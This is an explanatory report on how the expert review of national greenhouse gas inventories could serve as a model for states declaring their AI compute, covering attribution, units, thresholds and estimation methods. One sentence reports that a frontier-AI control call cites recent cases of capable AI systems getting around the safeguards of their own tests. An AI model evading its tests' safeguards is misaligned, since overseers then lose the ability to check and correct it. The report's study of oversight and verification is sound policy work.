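# Expert Review of National Greenhouse Gas Inventories as a Model for AI Compute Declarations

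## How emissions reports are checked, and why compute might be reported the same way

In the expert review of national greenhouse gas inventories, the United Nations climate secretariat and specialists from many countries check what states report about their emissions. An inventory is a state's yearly account of the greenhouse gases that human activity released on its territory and the carbon that its forests and soils absorbed. Industrialised countries have filed inventories since the 1990s, and foreign experts have examined them individually since 2000. Researchers working on possible AI treaties have proposed that states also report the computing capacity they hold for training and running AI models. No treaty yet requires such a compute declaration, so the rules for checking one are still open. Emissions review is a long-running example of how states can check one another's figures.

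Countries calculate most of their emissions rather than measuring them directly. A national agency multiplies activity data (the measured amount of something that causes emissions) by an emission factor (the emissions each unit produces). For example, burning 10 million tonnes of coal at about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne emits about 24 million tonnes. The agency does this for energy use, industrial processes, farming, land use and waste, adds up the results and submits them as a national inventory report, which consists of standard data tables and a long document explaining the methods.

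The Annex I Parties must file a greenhouse gas inventory every year. They are the industrialised states listed in the first annex to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 climate treaty, and there are 43 of them, counting the European Union as one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a scientific body, writes the common methods, known as the IPCC Guidelines, which are grouped into tiers ranging from simple defaults to detailed models. Only the Conference of the Parties, the annual meeting of the treaty's members, can make them binding. It decides which edition applies, how the tables are laid out, when they are due and how they are reviewed. A permanent secretariat in Bonn carries out the work. When the Conference adopted new review rules in 2014, it also had to excuse late tables for the following year because the official reporting software did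 not work.

Those rules, the UNFCCC's *Guidelines for the technical review of information reported under the Convention*, name five qualities that review should promote in a state's figures. In plain terms they are:

- Transparency: the report explains its data, assumptions and methods well enough for an outsider to follow and repeat the calculation.
- Accuracy: the estimates are neither too high nor too low, as far as anyone can judge, and the agency has narrowed the uncertainty where it can.
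- Completeness: the report covers every source and gas for which agreed methods exist, across the whole territory.
- Consistency: the agency uses the same methods for every year, so that a change in the figures reflects a change in emissions.
- Comparability: all states use the same methods and formats, so that a reader can set one country's figures beside another's.

All five principles would suit a compute declaration with little rewording. Transparency would be the hardest to achieve, since governments have stronger reasons to hide a military data centre than a cement works.

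### From the Convention to Kyoto and Paris

Review under the Convention began in 1995 with national communications, the broad reports in which states describe their emissions and climate policies. A separate technical review of inventories followed in 2000, at first as a trial. Under the 2014 rules, every Annex I inventory is subject to review. The UNFCCC guidelines call for a "facilitative, non-confrontational, open and transparent" examination. One aim is to help states report better, and review teams may not make political judgements. A team that finds a fault asks questions, offers advice and records the issue in its report.

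The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, gave most industrialised countries binding limits on their emissions, at first for 2008 to 2012, and let them trade the right to emit. States could now make money by understating their emissions. Reviewers under the Protocol could therefore replace a faulty estimate with one of their own, and could refer an unresolved problem to a compliance committee, which could suspend a state from trading. The second and last period of limits ended in 2020.

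Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target, but all parties report and are reviewed under a single system, the enhanced transparency framework, which gives developing countries some leeway. The Paris rules have since absorbed the older inventory review. According to the UNFCCC's *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories of Parties included in Annex I* (2025), the Conference decided at its 24th session that parties to the Paris Agreement must also use the Paris rules to prepare and review their yearly Convention inventories. Each country must submit a broader report every second year, and a full review accompanies it. In the years between, the secretariat carries out a simplified review, a largely automated check of the data tables without an expert team.

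2025 was one of those years. Forty-two Annex I Parties filed inventories, and the secretariat reviewed 41 of them between 15 April and 5 August. It did not review the European Union's inventory, which compiles the reports of member states that had each already been checked. The United States had not filed when the secretariat published its report in October.

Between the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, expert review expanded from a few dozen countries to nearly all of them but lost most of its enforcement power. Designers of a compute regime would face the same trade-off, because fewer states are likely to admit reviewers as the consequences of an adverse finding become more severe.

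### Why compute can be counted

Compute means the capacity used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from AI accelerators, chips designed for AI calculations, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Nvidia's H100 is a well-known accelerator, and specialists often express the performance of other chips in H100-equivalents. A state could calculate its compute much as it calculates emissions, with the number of chips in place of activity data and the performance of each chip in place of the emission factor. For example, a hypothetical state with 40,000 accelerators of one type, each performing like 2.5 H100s, would declare 100,000 H100-equivalents.

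AI development also depends on data and algorithms, but a government can copy those or move them unseen. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (University of Oxford, July 2025) that verifiable controls are easier to place on compute because it is a physical asset. Electricity is physical too, but it has so many other uses that accounting for it would intrude on far more than AI, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

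Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour looking for chips over looking for data centres. Few companies make the chips, so monitors can follow them from the factory. A covert data centre may be hard to spot, and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

Undeclared chips are easier for outsiders to find when more of them are in one place. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judge that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide because of their size and power draw, and that intelligence services could probably locate sites with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Nobody has tested these judgements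 against a state that was trying to hide its chips.

Compute is easier to check than emissions in one respect. An inspector can walk into a data centre and count the chips, whereas a reviewer can only redo the calculation for coal that has already been burnt. But chips, unlike power stations, are easy to move, since a rack of them fits in a lorry.

### Who has proposed declarations

The most detailed scheme is a treaty text that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted in November 2025. MIRI is a Californian organisation that wants to halt work towards AI much smarter than humans. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state would give a new technical body a register of all its clusters of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their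 serial numbers where available and the connections between them. The state would update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and a broken chip would count as working until the body had certified its destruction. States would also have to report larger training runs before starting them. Emissions inventories are much less detailed, mostly giving national totals for each kind of source.

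The draft relies on inspection to verify the register. Other parties would visit sites, check documents and inventories against what they found, and carry out challenge inspections. The United States and China, the two founding members of the treaty's council, would also each verify compliance themselves. The article on the register does not provide for a panel of independent foreign experts to review a state's figures and publish its findings. Another article provides for "reviews" by the technical body, but these would test AI models to show whether the treaty's thresholds need to change. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite for declaring chips also come from arms control: the warship inventories under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the exchange of site coordinates under the START I treaty of 1991.

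In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe something closer to emissions reporting. They outline a hypothetical path, which they do not recommend, for governments to reach such a treaty in stages. The United States and China would start with limited declarations about AI hardware and chips. Later they would exchange annual confidential disclosures on their most consequential AI systems, covering each system's purpose, the hardware that runs it, and the locations and capacities of data centres. These disclosures would resemble the yearly reports, in an agreed form, that climate reviewers check.

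In a working paper for the American research organisation RAND, subtitled "Six Layers of Verification", Baker and colleagues propose that AI companies and cloud providers be required to declare, in confidence, the large clusters they own and what they use them for. They define large-scale use as thousands of chips running for several months. Declarations of use would contain a company's most valuable secrets, including trained models, data and code, so the scheme would be acceptable only with technology that can test this material without revealing it. Declarations of ownership are less sensitive. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

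The six layers are meant to catch false or incomplete declarations: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. A government body or a third party could do the checking, and Baker and colleagues give the International Atomic Energy Agency as the nuclear example of a third party. They allow for the possibility that a declaration is a lie. Climate reviewers usually assume that the agency did its best and may have made mistakes, so their procedures would need strengthening before they could catch deliberate concealment.

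The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues sorts possible agreements into five families, from sharing knowledge to regulating AI, and rates how well states could verify each. It rates rules on what data centres compute as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. The report focuses mainly on proving that a computation followed a rule, with chip counts only as groundwork. Harack and colleagues expect each state to show its own compliance while checking that of its peers, as states do in climate review. However, their scheme would depend on special hardware in data centres and on a facility that all sides had verified, whereas climate review depends on experts reading reports.

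Scher and Thiergart describe the simplest method, which governments could start using immediately. States report their chips, and international inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Aaron Scher is an author of three of the four works and Miles Brundage of two, so the works' agreement that chips are what to track is weaker evidence than four independent findings would be.

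Official proposals have taken a different approach. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI models and for a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) refers to recent cases of capable AI systems getting around the safeguards of their own tests.

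On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. None involves states declaring their compute. The third is closest to climate practice, but its experts would examine companies rather than states. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

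### Counting towards a treaty's entry into force

Governments could use compute figures to set limits or plan inspections. A more modest use would be to decide when a treaty has enough members to take effect, which has a direct precedent in climate law.

The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 parties to the Convention had ratified it, including Annex I Parties responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Article 25 based these shares on the emissions that states had reported in their first national communications by the day the Protocol was adopted in December 1997. The table of reported emissions covered 34 states, with the United States at 36.1 per cent and Russia at 17.4 per cent. Ukraine, a large emitter, had not yet reported, so its emissions counted neither towards the threshold nor in the total. After the United States rejected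 the Protocol in 2001, it could not take effect without Russia, because the other 32 states together accounted for only 46.5 per cent. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the Protocol entered into force in February 2005.

Expert teams had reviewed most of those first national communications, but these were general reviews that covered policies as well as numbers. There was no dedicated review of inventories yet, and Article 25 did not make review a condition. Negotiators took more care over the figures that set each country's emissions limit. Expert teams examined those figures in 2007 and 2008.

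Article 21 of the Paris Agreement extended the rule to the whole world and to all greenhouse gases. It required 55 parties with at least "an estimated 55 per cent" of global emissions, based on the latest figure each had communicated by the agreement's adoption in December 2015. China's figure, about a fifth of the total, was for 2005, and India's was for 2000. Both came from developing countries' national communications, which no expert team reviewed, whereas industrialised countries' figures came from regularly reviewed inventories. The world total therefore combined reviewed and unreviewed figures from years more than a decade apart. This did little harm because ratifications soon went well past the threshold.

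An AI treaty with a similar clause might have less room for error, because a few states could hold most of the compute. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world has 20 million H100-equivalents. State A declares 9 million, State B 4 million, and all other states together 7 million. If the treaty needs ratifiers with 55 per cent of world compute, the states other than A can bring it into force with exactly that share, 11 million out of 20 million. If State B omits 1 million from its declaration, the declared world total falls to 19 million and the share outside State A to 52.6 per cent, which gives A a veto. Neither the Kyoto nor the Paris clause would have caught the omission, since both treated the figures states communicated as final.

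The climate negotiators also had data to work from. The Convention of 1992 had already obliged states to report their emissions, so most of the figures were on file by 1997. Drafters of a compute clause would first need an agreement to report, perhaps along the lines of the early declarations in the appendix by Scher and colleagues, or would have to accept outside estimates. They would also need to keep the figures current, because the number of chips is growing quickly. Kyoto's figures stood for seven years between adoption and entry into force, while Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone.

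## Deciding what to count, whose it is and in what unit

Before anyone can check compute declarations, the states filing them have to agree on whose compute each declares, which equipment counts, and how to add up different kinds of chips. Climate negotiators had to settle the same questions for emissions.

### Territory, ownership or use

Under the IPCC Guidelines, each country counts the emissions that occur on its territory and in the offshore areas under its jurisdiction, regardless of who owns a factory or buys its products (Sanz Sánchez, Bhattacharya and Mareckova, *Reporting Guidance and Tables*, 2006). The UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its nineteenth session* (2014) also rules out corrections for trade in electricity, so a country that imports power from a coal plant across the border reports none of that plant's emissions.

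The exceptions mostly concern things that move. States report the fuel burned on international flights and voyages separately from their national totals, so that it is included in the world's records without being assigned to any one country. Emissions from road vehicles and deep-sea fishing boats count toward the country where the fuel was sold, even if it was burned elsewhere. Pipeline leaks count toward the country where the leaking section lies. The rule for road fuel is practical, since a government can find out how much diesel its filling stations sold but not where every litre was burned.

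A data centre could count towards the total of the state where it stands, the home state of the company that owns the chips, or the home state of the company that uses them. In an invented example, a data centre in Malaysia holds 100,000 H100-equivalents. An American company owns the chips and a Chinese company rents all of them. The table gives the result for six combinations of rules.

| Malaysia's rule | United States' rule | China's rule | Who declares it | Declared in total |
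|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Territory | Territory | Malaysia | 100,000 |
| Ownership | Ownership | Ownership | United States | 100,000 |
| Use | Use | Use | China | 100,000 |
| Territory | Ownership | Territory | Malaysia, United States | 200,000 |
| Territory | Ownership | Use | All three | 300,000 |
| Ownership | Territory | Territory | Nobody | 0 |

The total is right if all three states use the same rule. If each state picks its own, there are 27 combinations, of which 12 count the data centre once, seven count it two or three times and eight leave it out. States would choose with their own interests in mind. Under a treaty that capped compute, each would gain from a rule that left the data centre out of its declaration, and all three could truthfully declare nothing. If a larger share of world compute brought more votes, all three would want to include it.

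Real data centres in the region are harder to assign to a state than the invented one. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) describes a site in Johor, Malaysia, with an estimated 584,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware partly from satellite images, lists the chips' owner as unknown. It is therefore unclear which state would have to declare them under an ownership rule.

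Even when the owner is known, its nationality may not be obvious. Aolani Cloud leases Nvidia servers in Malaysia to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. According to The Decoder, Aolani's investors include a Singapore venture-capital firm, its holding company is in the Cayman Islands, and it insists that its customers do not own the chips or have any claim over them. A planned expansion would let ByteDance use about 36,000 more processors, which Aolani would formally own and operate. *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that it is not clear who is paying for them. An ownership rule might assign this cluster to the Cayman Islands, a use rule to China and a territorial rule to Malaysia.

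The building and the chips may also have different owners. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) estimates that Oracle, an American company, has about 84,000 H100-equivalents on the Indonesian island of Batam. Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025) reported that Oracle would lease the premises from DayOne, a Singapore company whose largest customer is ByteDance. Counting by the name on the building can mislead in Malaysia too. ISEAS, a Singapore research institute, warns in *Behind Malaysia’s Data Centre Boom* that counting the big cloud companies understates the Chinese presence, much of which is in colocation facilities, where tenants install equipment in someone else's building.

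Territory is the best basis for the main total. Only the host state can let inspectors in, and a building stays in one place, while a rental contract can change hands in a day. However, a territorial total would make Malaysia look like a considerable AI power even though foreigners control many of the chips there. States could address this by listing foreign-owned and foreign-used compute on separate lines outside the total, as they do with international aviation fuel. Companies' home states could report the companies' holdings abroad in the same way, and reviewers could then match the two lists.

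The MIRI draft is not quite clear about which state should count a foreign-owned data centre. Scher and colleagues make each state responsible for clusters "within their jurisdiction", but the register is to cover "their" clusters. Governments claim jurisdiction over their own companies abroad as well as over their own territory, so Malaysia and the United States could both count an American-owned data centre in Malaysia, or each could leave it to the other.

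### A yearly flow and a stock of movable objects

An inventory measures a flow, the emissions over a calendar year, whereas chips are a stock, and their number depends on the day they are counted. If one state counts its chips at the end of March and another at the end of June, 10,000 accelerators that moved from the first to the second in May will appear in both declarations. The MIRI draft sets no common date for updating the registers, which a treaty would need if it relied on declarations to calculate national shares.

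If all states count their chips on the same date, chips in transit that day are left off both declarations, because the sending state no longer has them and the receiving state does not have them yet. Scher and colleagues would have both states arrange routing, custody and receipt with the treaty's technical body, and would monitor new chips from the factory until they are installed in a declared cluster. A simpler rule would keep a chip on the sender's declaration, on a line for goods in transit, until the receiver confirms its arrival. Some of the paperwork already exists. In July 2025, Malaysia announced that it would require permits for every export, trans-shipment and transit of high-performance American chips (The Star, *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access*, 2025).

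States could instead report how many operations they carried out, which equals their computing capacity multiplied by time and by the share of capacity in use. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, would need 7.3 days to carry out 10²² operations, the threshold at which their treaty would start to monitor a training run. The same chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the threshold at which the treaty would ban a run.

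Chinese officials already use a measure of flow. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Computing power paradigm shift spurs Shanghai's AI infrastructure push* (2026) describes a move towards assessing computing power by the consumption of tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. China was using more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). Tokens are a sensible basis for billing but a poor one for a treaty, because a token from a large model takes far more computing than one from a small model, and a company training a new model may sell no tokens while it does so.

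A report of use would also leave out idle chips. Greenhouse gas inventories leave out unburnt coal in the same way, which does no harm because that coal has caused no warming. But the owner of ten thousand accelerators that were switched off all year could have them running within days. A treaty meant to prevent a sudden build-up therefore has to count capacity, and it also needs reports of use if it limits training.

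Scher and colleagues count capacity, which they interpret broadly. Surplus, decommissioned and broken chips stay on the register, and nobody may salvage or resell their parts without permission. Chips in the same place count as one cluster even if they aren't connected, so under the draft's wording a warehouse of boxed accelerators would have to be registered. Switched-off chips also count, and inspectors would keep checking that they stay off.

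The purpose of the equipment matters little in the draft, just as an inventory counts the carbon dioxide from a boiler regardless of what the boiler heats. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no clear line between AI chips and others. They would cover any chips above the threshold that someone could configure for AI, including hardware built for something else. A large enough collection of gaming graphics cards could therefore be covered, though a few old games consoles would not reach the threshold.

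It is harder to decide whether to count scientific machines. Dongarra (2026) describes LineShine, a new supercomputer in Shenzhen that has no accelerators. It runs on Chinese-designed general-purpose processors, each with 304 cores and very fast memory. A declaration limited to accelerators would leave it out, even though such processors can also run AI models. The MIRI draft includes "every supercomputer" among its examples of clusters to register, which is blunt but leaves less to argue about.

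### How small is too small

Every count needs a lower limit. The Paris rules allow a state to skip a category of emissions if estimating it would take disproportionate effort for an insignificant amount. UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* defines insignificant as below 0.05 per cent of the national total, excluding land use and forestry, or 500 kilotonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, whichever is lower. The 500-kilotonne limit only matters for countries that emit more than a billion tonnes a year. For a country that emits 100 million tonnes, the limit is 50 kilotonnes.

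Two further conditions stop states from abusing the allowance. The skipped categories together must stay below 0.1 per cent of the total, and a state that has estimated a category must keep reporting it for as long as the emissions continue. Developing countries that need the leeway may double all three limits.

The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to a single cluster, whatever the size of the country. Scher and colleagues derived it from how long a training run would take on that many chips. They also wanted to exempt hobbyists, very few of whom own that many, and they expect that a treaty body might later have to lower the limit to eight. The climate limit, by contrast, applies to a whole category. National fuel statistics cover all boilers at once, so an inventory includes even the smallest ones.

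The difference shows up when there are many small clusters. Suppose a state has 2 million H100-equivalents, and 1,000 of its companies and universities own 15 each. None of them reaches the MIRI threshold, so the register would omit 15,000 H100-equivalents. A limit of 0.1 per cent on everything left out would allow only 2,000. The draft does forbid states to split up clusters to avoid registration, and calls for reasonable efforts to watch chip sales, but it doesn't limit the total below the threshold. In a small state with 20,000 H100-equivalents, however, 0.05 per cent would be 10, and the MIRI threshold would be more generous.

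A compute treaty could use both a cluster threshold, to decide which sites a state must list individually, and a national ceiling, to limit how much it could leave out. To show that it was under the ceiling, the state would need only a rough estimate from import and sales records. The climate rules similarly require a state to estimate the likely size of a skipped category from approximate data and default factors.

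### Adding up unlike things

A tonne of methane warms the climate much more than a tonne of carbon dioxide, but it stays in the air for a shorter time. Inventory compilers use global warming potentials to add the two. The potential of a gas is the warming effect of one tonne over a set period, divided by that of one tonne of carbon dioxide over the same period. Multiplying the tonnes of each gas by its potential gives tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

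Scientists estimate these values, but the parties decide which ones to use. At their 2013 meeting in Warsaw, they adopted the 100-year values from the IPCC's fourth assessment report for inventories from 2015 onwards. The Paris rules switched to those in the fifth report. As a result, a million tonnes of methane counts as 28 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent instead of 25 million, and a million tonnes of nitrous oxide counts as 265 million instead of 298 million.

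The choice of period matters more than the choice of report. The fifth report's value for methane rises to 84 when the period is shortened from 100 years to 20. A country that emits a million tonnes of methane ranks below one that emits 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide if the period is 100 years, but above it if the period is 20. There is no scientific answer to which period is right, but states needed a common one and chose 100 years.

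States must also report each gas separately, in tonnes, so that anyone who prefers a different period for comparing the gases' warming effects can recalculate the total. The UNFCCC guidelines of 2013 strongly encourage states to report gases with no agreed global warming potential as well, but outside the national total.

The H100-equivalent is a unit of the same sort, and its value depends on what one measures. Chips work faster when they use fewer bits to store each number. Scher and colleagues define their unit as 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, while Epoch AI bases its figures on 8-bit operations, which an H100 does twice as fast. The two methods agree for any chip that also doubles its speed at 8 bits, but not all chips do. The table below uses the peak speeds and memory sizes that Nvidia and Google publish for four accelerators.

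| Chip | Trillion operations a second, 16-bit | Same, 8-bit | Memory (GB) | H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed | By 8-bit speed | By memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 624 | 80 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Google TPU v4 | 275 | 275 | 32 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | 96 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.20 |

Google's chip is nearly twice as fast as the H20 at 16 bits and slightly slower at 8. The H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within American export limits for China, ranks last by 16-bit speed and first by memory. A state with 40,000 H20s could therefore declare 6,000 H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed or 48,000 by memory. The lower figure is a fair guide to how fast the state could train a model, but it understates how well the chips run finished models, because running them often depends more on memory than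 on speed.

Large training runs also depend on how fast chips exchange data with each other. Nvidia's H800, an earlier chip for the Chinese market, computes as fast as an H100 but exchanges data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. It still counts as one full H100-equivalent if the unit is based on computing speed or memory.

Scher and colleagues argue that operations per second matter more than other properties. But they would register any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory, so 14 H20s would cross the line on memory, while it would take 107 to cross it on speed. This works for a threshold, because either property can trigger registration, but a national total still has to rest on a single measure.

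The practice with gases suggests how to choose a unit without losing much information. States would declare the number of chips of each model, and the treaty body would adopt a table of conversion factors, which it could later revise. If a model was too new to have a factor, states would report the number of chips but leave them out of the total. Analysts who cared about memory or networking could calculate their own totals from the same declarations.

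### China's computing-power statistics

China already publishes a national total, though not for other states to check. At the end of September 2026 it had 2,592 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second) of "intelligent" computing power, the official term for computing suited to AI, up 146 per cent from a year earlier. The figure comes from an official of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), cited by 周 and 赵 (2026) in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, a dispatch for the state news agency Xinhua. The government has set a target of 9,800 EFLOPS for 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026).

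The dispatch does not give the precision, without which the total could mean very different things. The best clue is the total the ministry announced for the end of March. *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), in Xinhua Daily Telegraph, reported that total, and CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, gave the same amount as 1.88 million PFLOPS at 16-bit precision. If the September figure uses the same precision, it comes to about 2.6 million H100-equivalents, or half as many if 8-bit operations are assumed. The total grew by 38 per cent in the six months between the two figures, which shows how much the date of a declaration would also matter.

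Older figures do not fit the series. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) gave the ministry's total for the end of 2024 as 280 EFLOPS, of which 90 were intelligent. A year later, the intelligent part alone was 1,590 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). It is hard to believe that construction explains a nearly eighteenfold rise in twelve months, especially since capacity grew about two and a half times in the year to September 2026. The 1,590 figure is also about fifteen times the 105 EFLOPS implied by MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), which aimed for 300 EFLOPS by 2025, with 35 per cent of it intelligent.

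A change in numerical precision could explain much of the jump. The plan's glossary defines computing power as the sum of general, intelligent and supercomputing capacity without stating a precision, but it equates one EFLOPS with five Tianhe-2A supercomputers. Five of those machines have a combined peak of about 0.5 EFLOPS at 64-bit precision and about 1 EFLOPS at 32-bit, so the older series was probably measured in 32-bit operations. Switching from 32 to 16 bits multiplies the rated speed of an A100 by sixteen. The ministry may also have widened its coverage. Under the climate rules, a state that changed its method like this would have to recalculate the earlier years and explain why.

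Comparisons with foreign statistics can mislead even more. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared the ministry's 1,882 EFLOPS with China's total in the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, and reported that some experts suggested China had a "dark pool" of compute. However, the Top500 ranks machines on a 64-bit test and includes only those whose owners submit results. Most commercial AI data centres, in China or elsewhere, never appear on it. Secrecy may well explain some of the gap, but the comparison can't show how much because the two totals measure different things.

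### Explaining the blanks

Even with agreed rules, a state will have gaps in its tables. The UNFCCC rules under the Paris Agreement require the state to fill each gap with a notation key, a short code for the reason. The last column of the table below shows how a compute declaration might use the same keys.

| Key | Meaning in an inventory | Possible use in a compute declaration |
|---|---|---|
| NO (not occurring) | The activity does not exist in the country | The state has no supercomputers |
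| NE (not estimated) | The activity may exist, but the state has made no estimate | Nobody has surveyed clusters below the threshold |
| NA (not applicable) | The activity exists but does not produce the gas in question | The state has computers of this type, but they cannot run AI models |
| IE (included elsewhere) | The figure is in another part of the inventory | The total for a cloud company already covers this site |
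| C (confidential) | Publishing the figure could reveal a secret | The site is a military one |

The 2013 guidelines require a state that enters the key NE to explain in its report why it has no estimate, and ask one that enters IE to say where the figure is included. IE would be particularly useful for compute if states used different rules of attribution. Malaysia could enter it for an American-owned data centre and point to the American declaration, and a reviewer could check whether that declaration included the chips.

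A notation key commits the state to a claim that may turn out to be false, whereas an empty cell could mean zero, unknown, forgotten or hidden. If a state enters NO (not occurring) for chips in storage, but customs records show a shipment that no data centre ever installed, reviewers can ask it to explain the contradiction. They can also follow the keys over time. In the UNFCCC secretariat's simplified reviews of 2025, changes in notation keys made up 42.1 per cent of the 7,712 findings, more than any other kind. Many such changes are harmless, as when an agency finally estimates a source that it used to mark NE (not estimated), but reviewers should ask why a state has replaced a number with a key.

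The MIRI draft has no notation keys. It asks for the serial numbers of chips "where available", so a state could leave the column empty because the numbers are unreadable, because nobody looked, or because it doesn't want to disclose them. A notation key would require the state to give the reason, and an inspector could open the rack to check it.

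## Choosing an estimation method and stating its uncertainty

Once states have agreed what to count, each has to come up with a figure, and some have much better data than others. The climate rules cope with this by offering several methods for the same source of emissions. All of them build on the equation behind the coal example:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

The methods differ in how much the national agency needs to know. For Tier 1, the agency multiplies a national statistic by a default factor from the IPCC Guidelines. Tier 2 uses data or factors specific to the country or its companies, and Tier 3 uses detailed models or measurements at individual plants. The IPCC explains in a brochure on the Guidelines that agencies with considerable resources can use sophisticated methods, while those with fewer resources can still use comparable ones.

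The Guidelines' chapter on electronics applies the tiers to the factories that make chips.

### A chip factory in three tiers

Chipmakers use fluorinated gases such as carbon tetrafluoride (CF₄) to etch patterns into silicon wafers and to clean their machines. Many of these gases warm the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Most of the emissions are gas that the machines do not break down. Some factories have control equipment that destroys much of this gas before it reaches the chimney. Continuous measurement is too expensive, so someone has to calculate what escapes.

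The simplest method needs no data from the factories at all. Bartos, Beu and colleagues (2006), in *Electronics Industry Emissions*, multiply three numbers:

emissions of a gas = default factor × design capacity × share of capacity in use

Design capacity is the area of silicon that the factories could process in a year. The default factor for CF₄ is 0.9 kilograms per square metre. Bartos and colleagues suggest assuming that 80 per cent of capacity is in use if the country has no figure of its own, because the world average ranged from 76 to 91 per cent between 1991 and 2000. They supplied a table of national capacities taken from commercial databases. For a hypothetical factory with a capacity of 40,000 square metres, Tier 1 gives 40,000 × 0.8 × 0.9 kilograms, or 28.8 tonnes of CF₄ a year.

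For Tier 2, the agency needs the factory's records of the gas it uses and of its control equipment:

emissions = gas bought × (1 − share left in the containers) × (1 − share broken down in the machines) × (1 − share sent to control equipment × share destroyed there)

Suppose the factory buys 40 tonnes of CF₄. By default, 10 per cent stays in the containers and goes back to the supplier. If the machines break down 20 per cent of the rest, 28.8 tonnes remain, the same as the Tier 1 result. But if half the gas passes through control equipment that destroys 90 per cent of it, only 15.8 tonnes escape. Tier 1 has no term for control equipment, so it would overstate this factory's emissions by more than 80 per cent. (The agency calculates separately the CF₄ that forms as a by-product of other gases.)

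Tier 3 uses the same equation with values measured for each process at the plant. Suppose measurements show that the machines break down 30 per cent of the gas instead of 20, and that the control equipment destroys only 72 per cent because it is sometimes overloaded or switched off. The result is 16.1 tonnes. The two errors in the Tier 2 calculation nearly cancelled out, which nobody could have known without measuring.

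Bartos and colleagues put the uncertainty at about 30 per cent for Tier 3 and up to 200 per cent for the Tier 1 factors. Beu, Raoux and colleagues (2019) lacked the data to calculate a figure for the Tier 1 factors, so their revision of the chapter, *Electronics Industry Emissions*, gives none. Even some Tier 2 defaults are very rough, such as the factor for CF₄ formed during one common cleaning process, which is uncertain by 600 per cent.

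The 2019 method starts from the area of silicon processed. When a company does not provide production figures, which many consider confidential, the fallback remains capacity multiplied by the share in use. Beu and colleagues dropped the table of national capacities because the industry changes so fast that a new one would soon have been wrong.

The old table was also inconsistent, because its 2003 figures covered only factories in production, while those for 2004 and 2005 included factories under construction or merely announced. Ireland's listed capacity rose from 17,500 square metres in 2003 to 43,000 in 2004. An agency using both figures would have calculated that Irish CF₄ emissions rose from 12.6 to 31 tonnes, even if the extra capacity was still under construction. Anyone estimating compute from lists of planned data centres could make the same mistake.

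### Deciding where to spend the effort

An agency doesn't have the resources to use the best method for everything, so the Guidelines contain decision trees, flow charts of yes-or-no questions that lead to a method. The first question in the electronics tree is whether companies can supply data on their gases. If they can, further questions about how they track and measure the gases lead to one of the Tier 2 or Tier 3 methods. If they cannot, the agency may use Tier 1, unless electronics is a key category and chipmaking is a significant part of it, in which case the agency has to collect the data.

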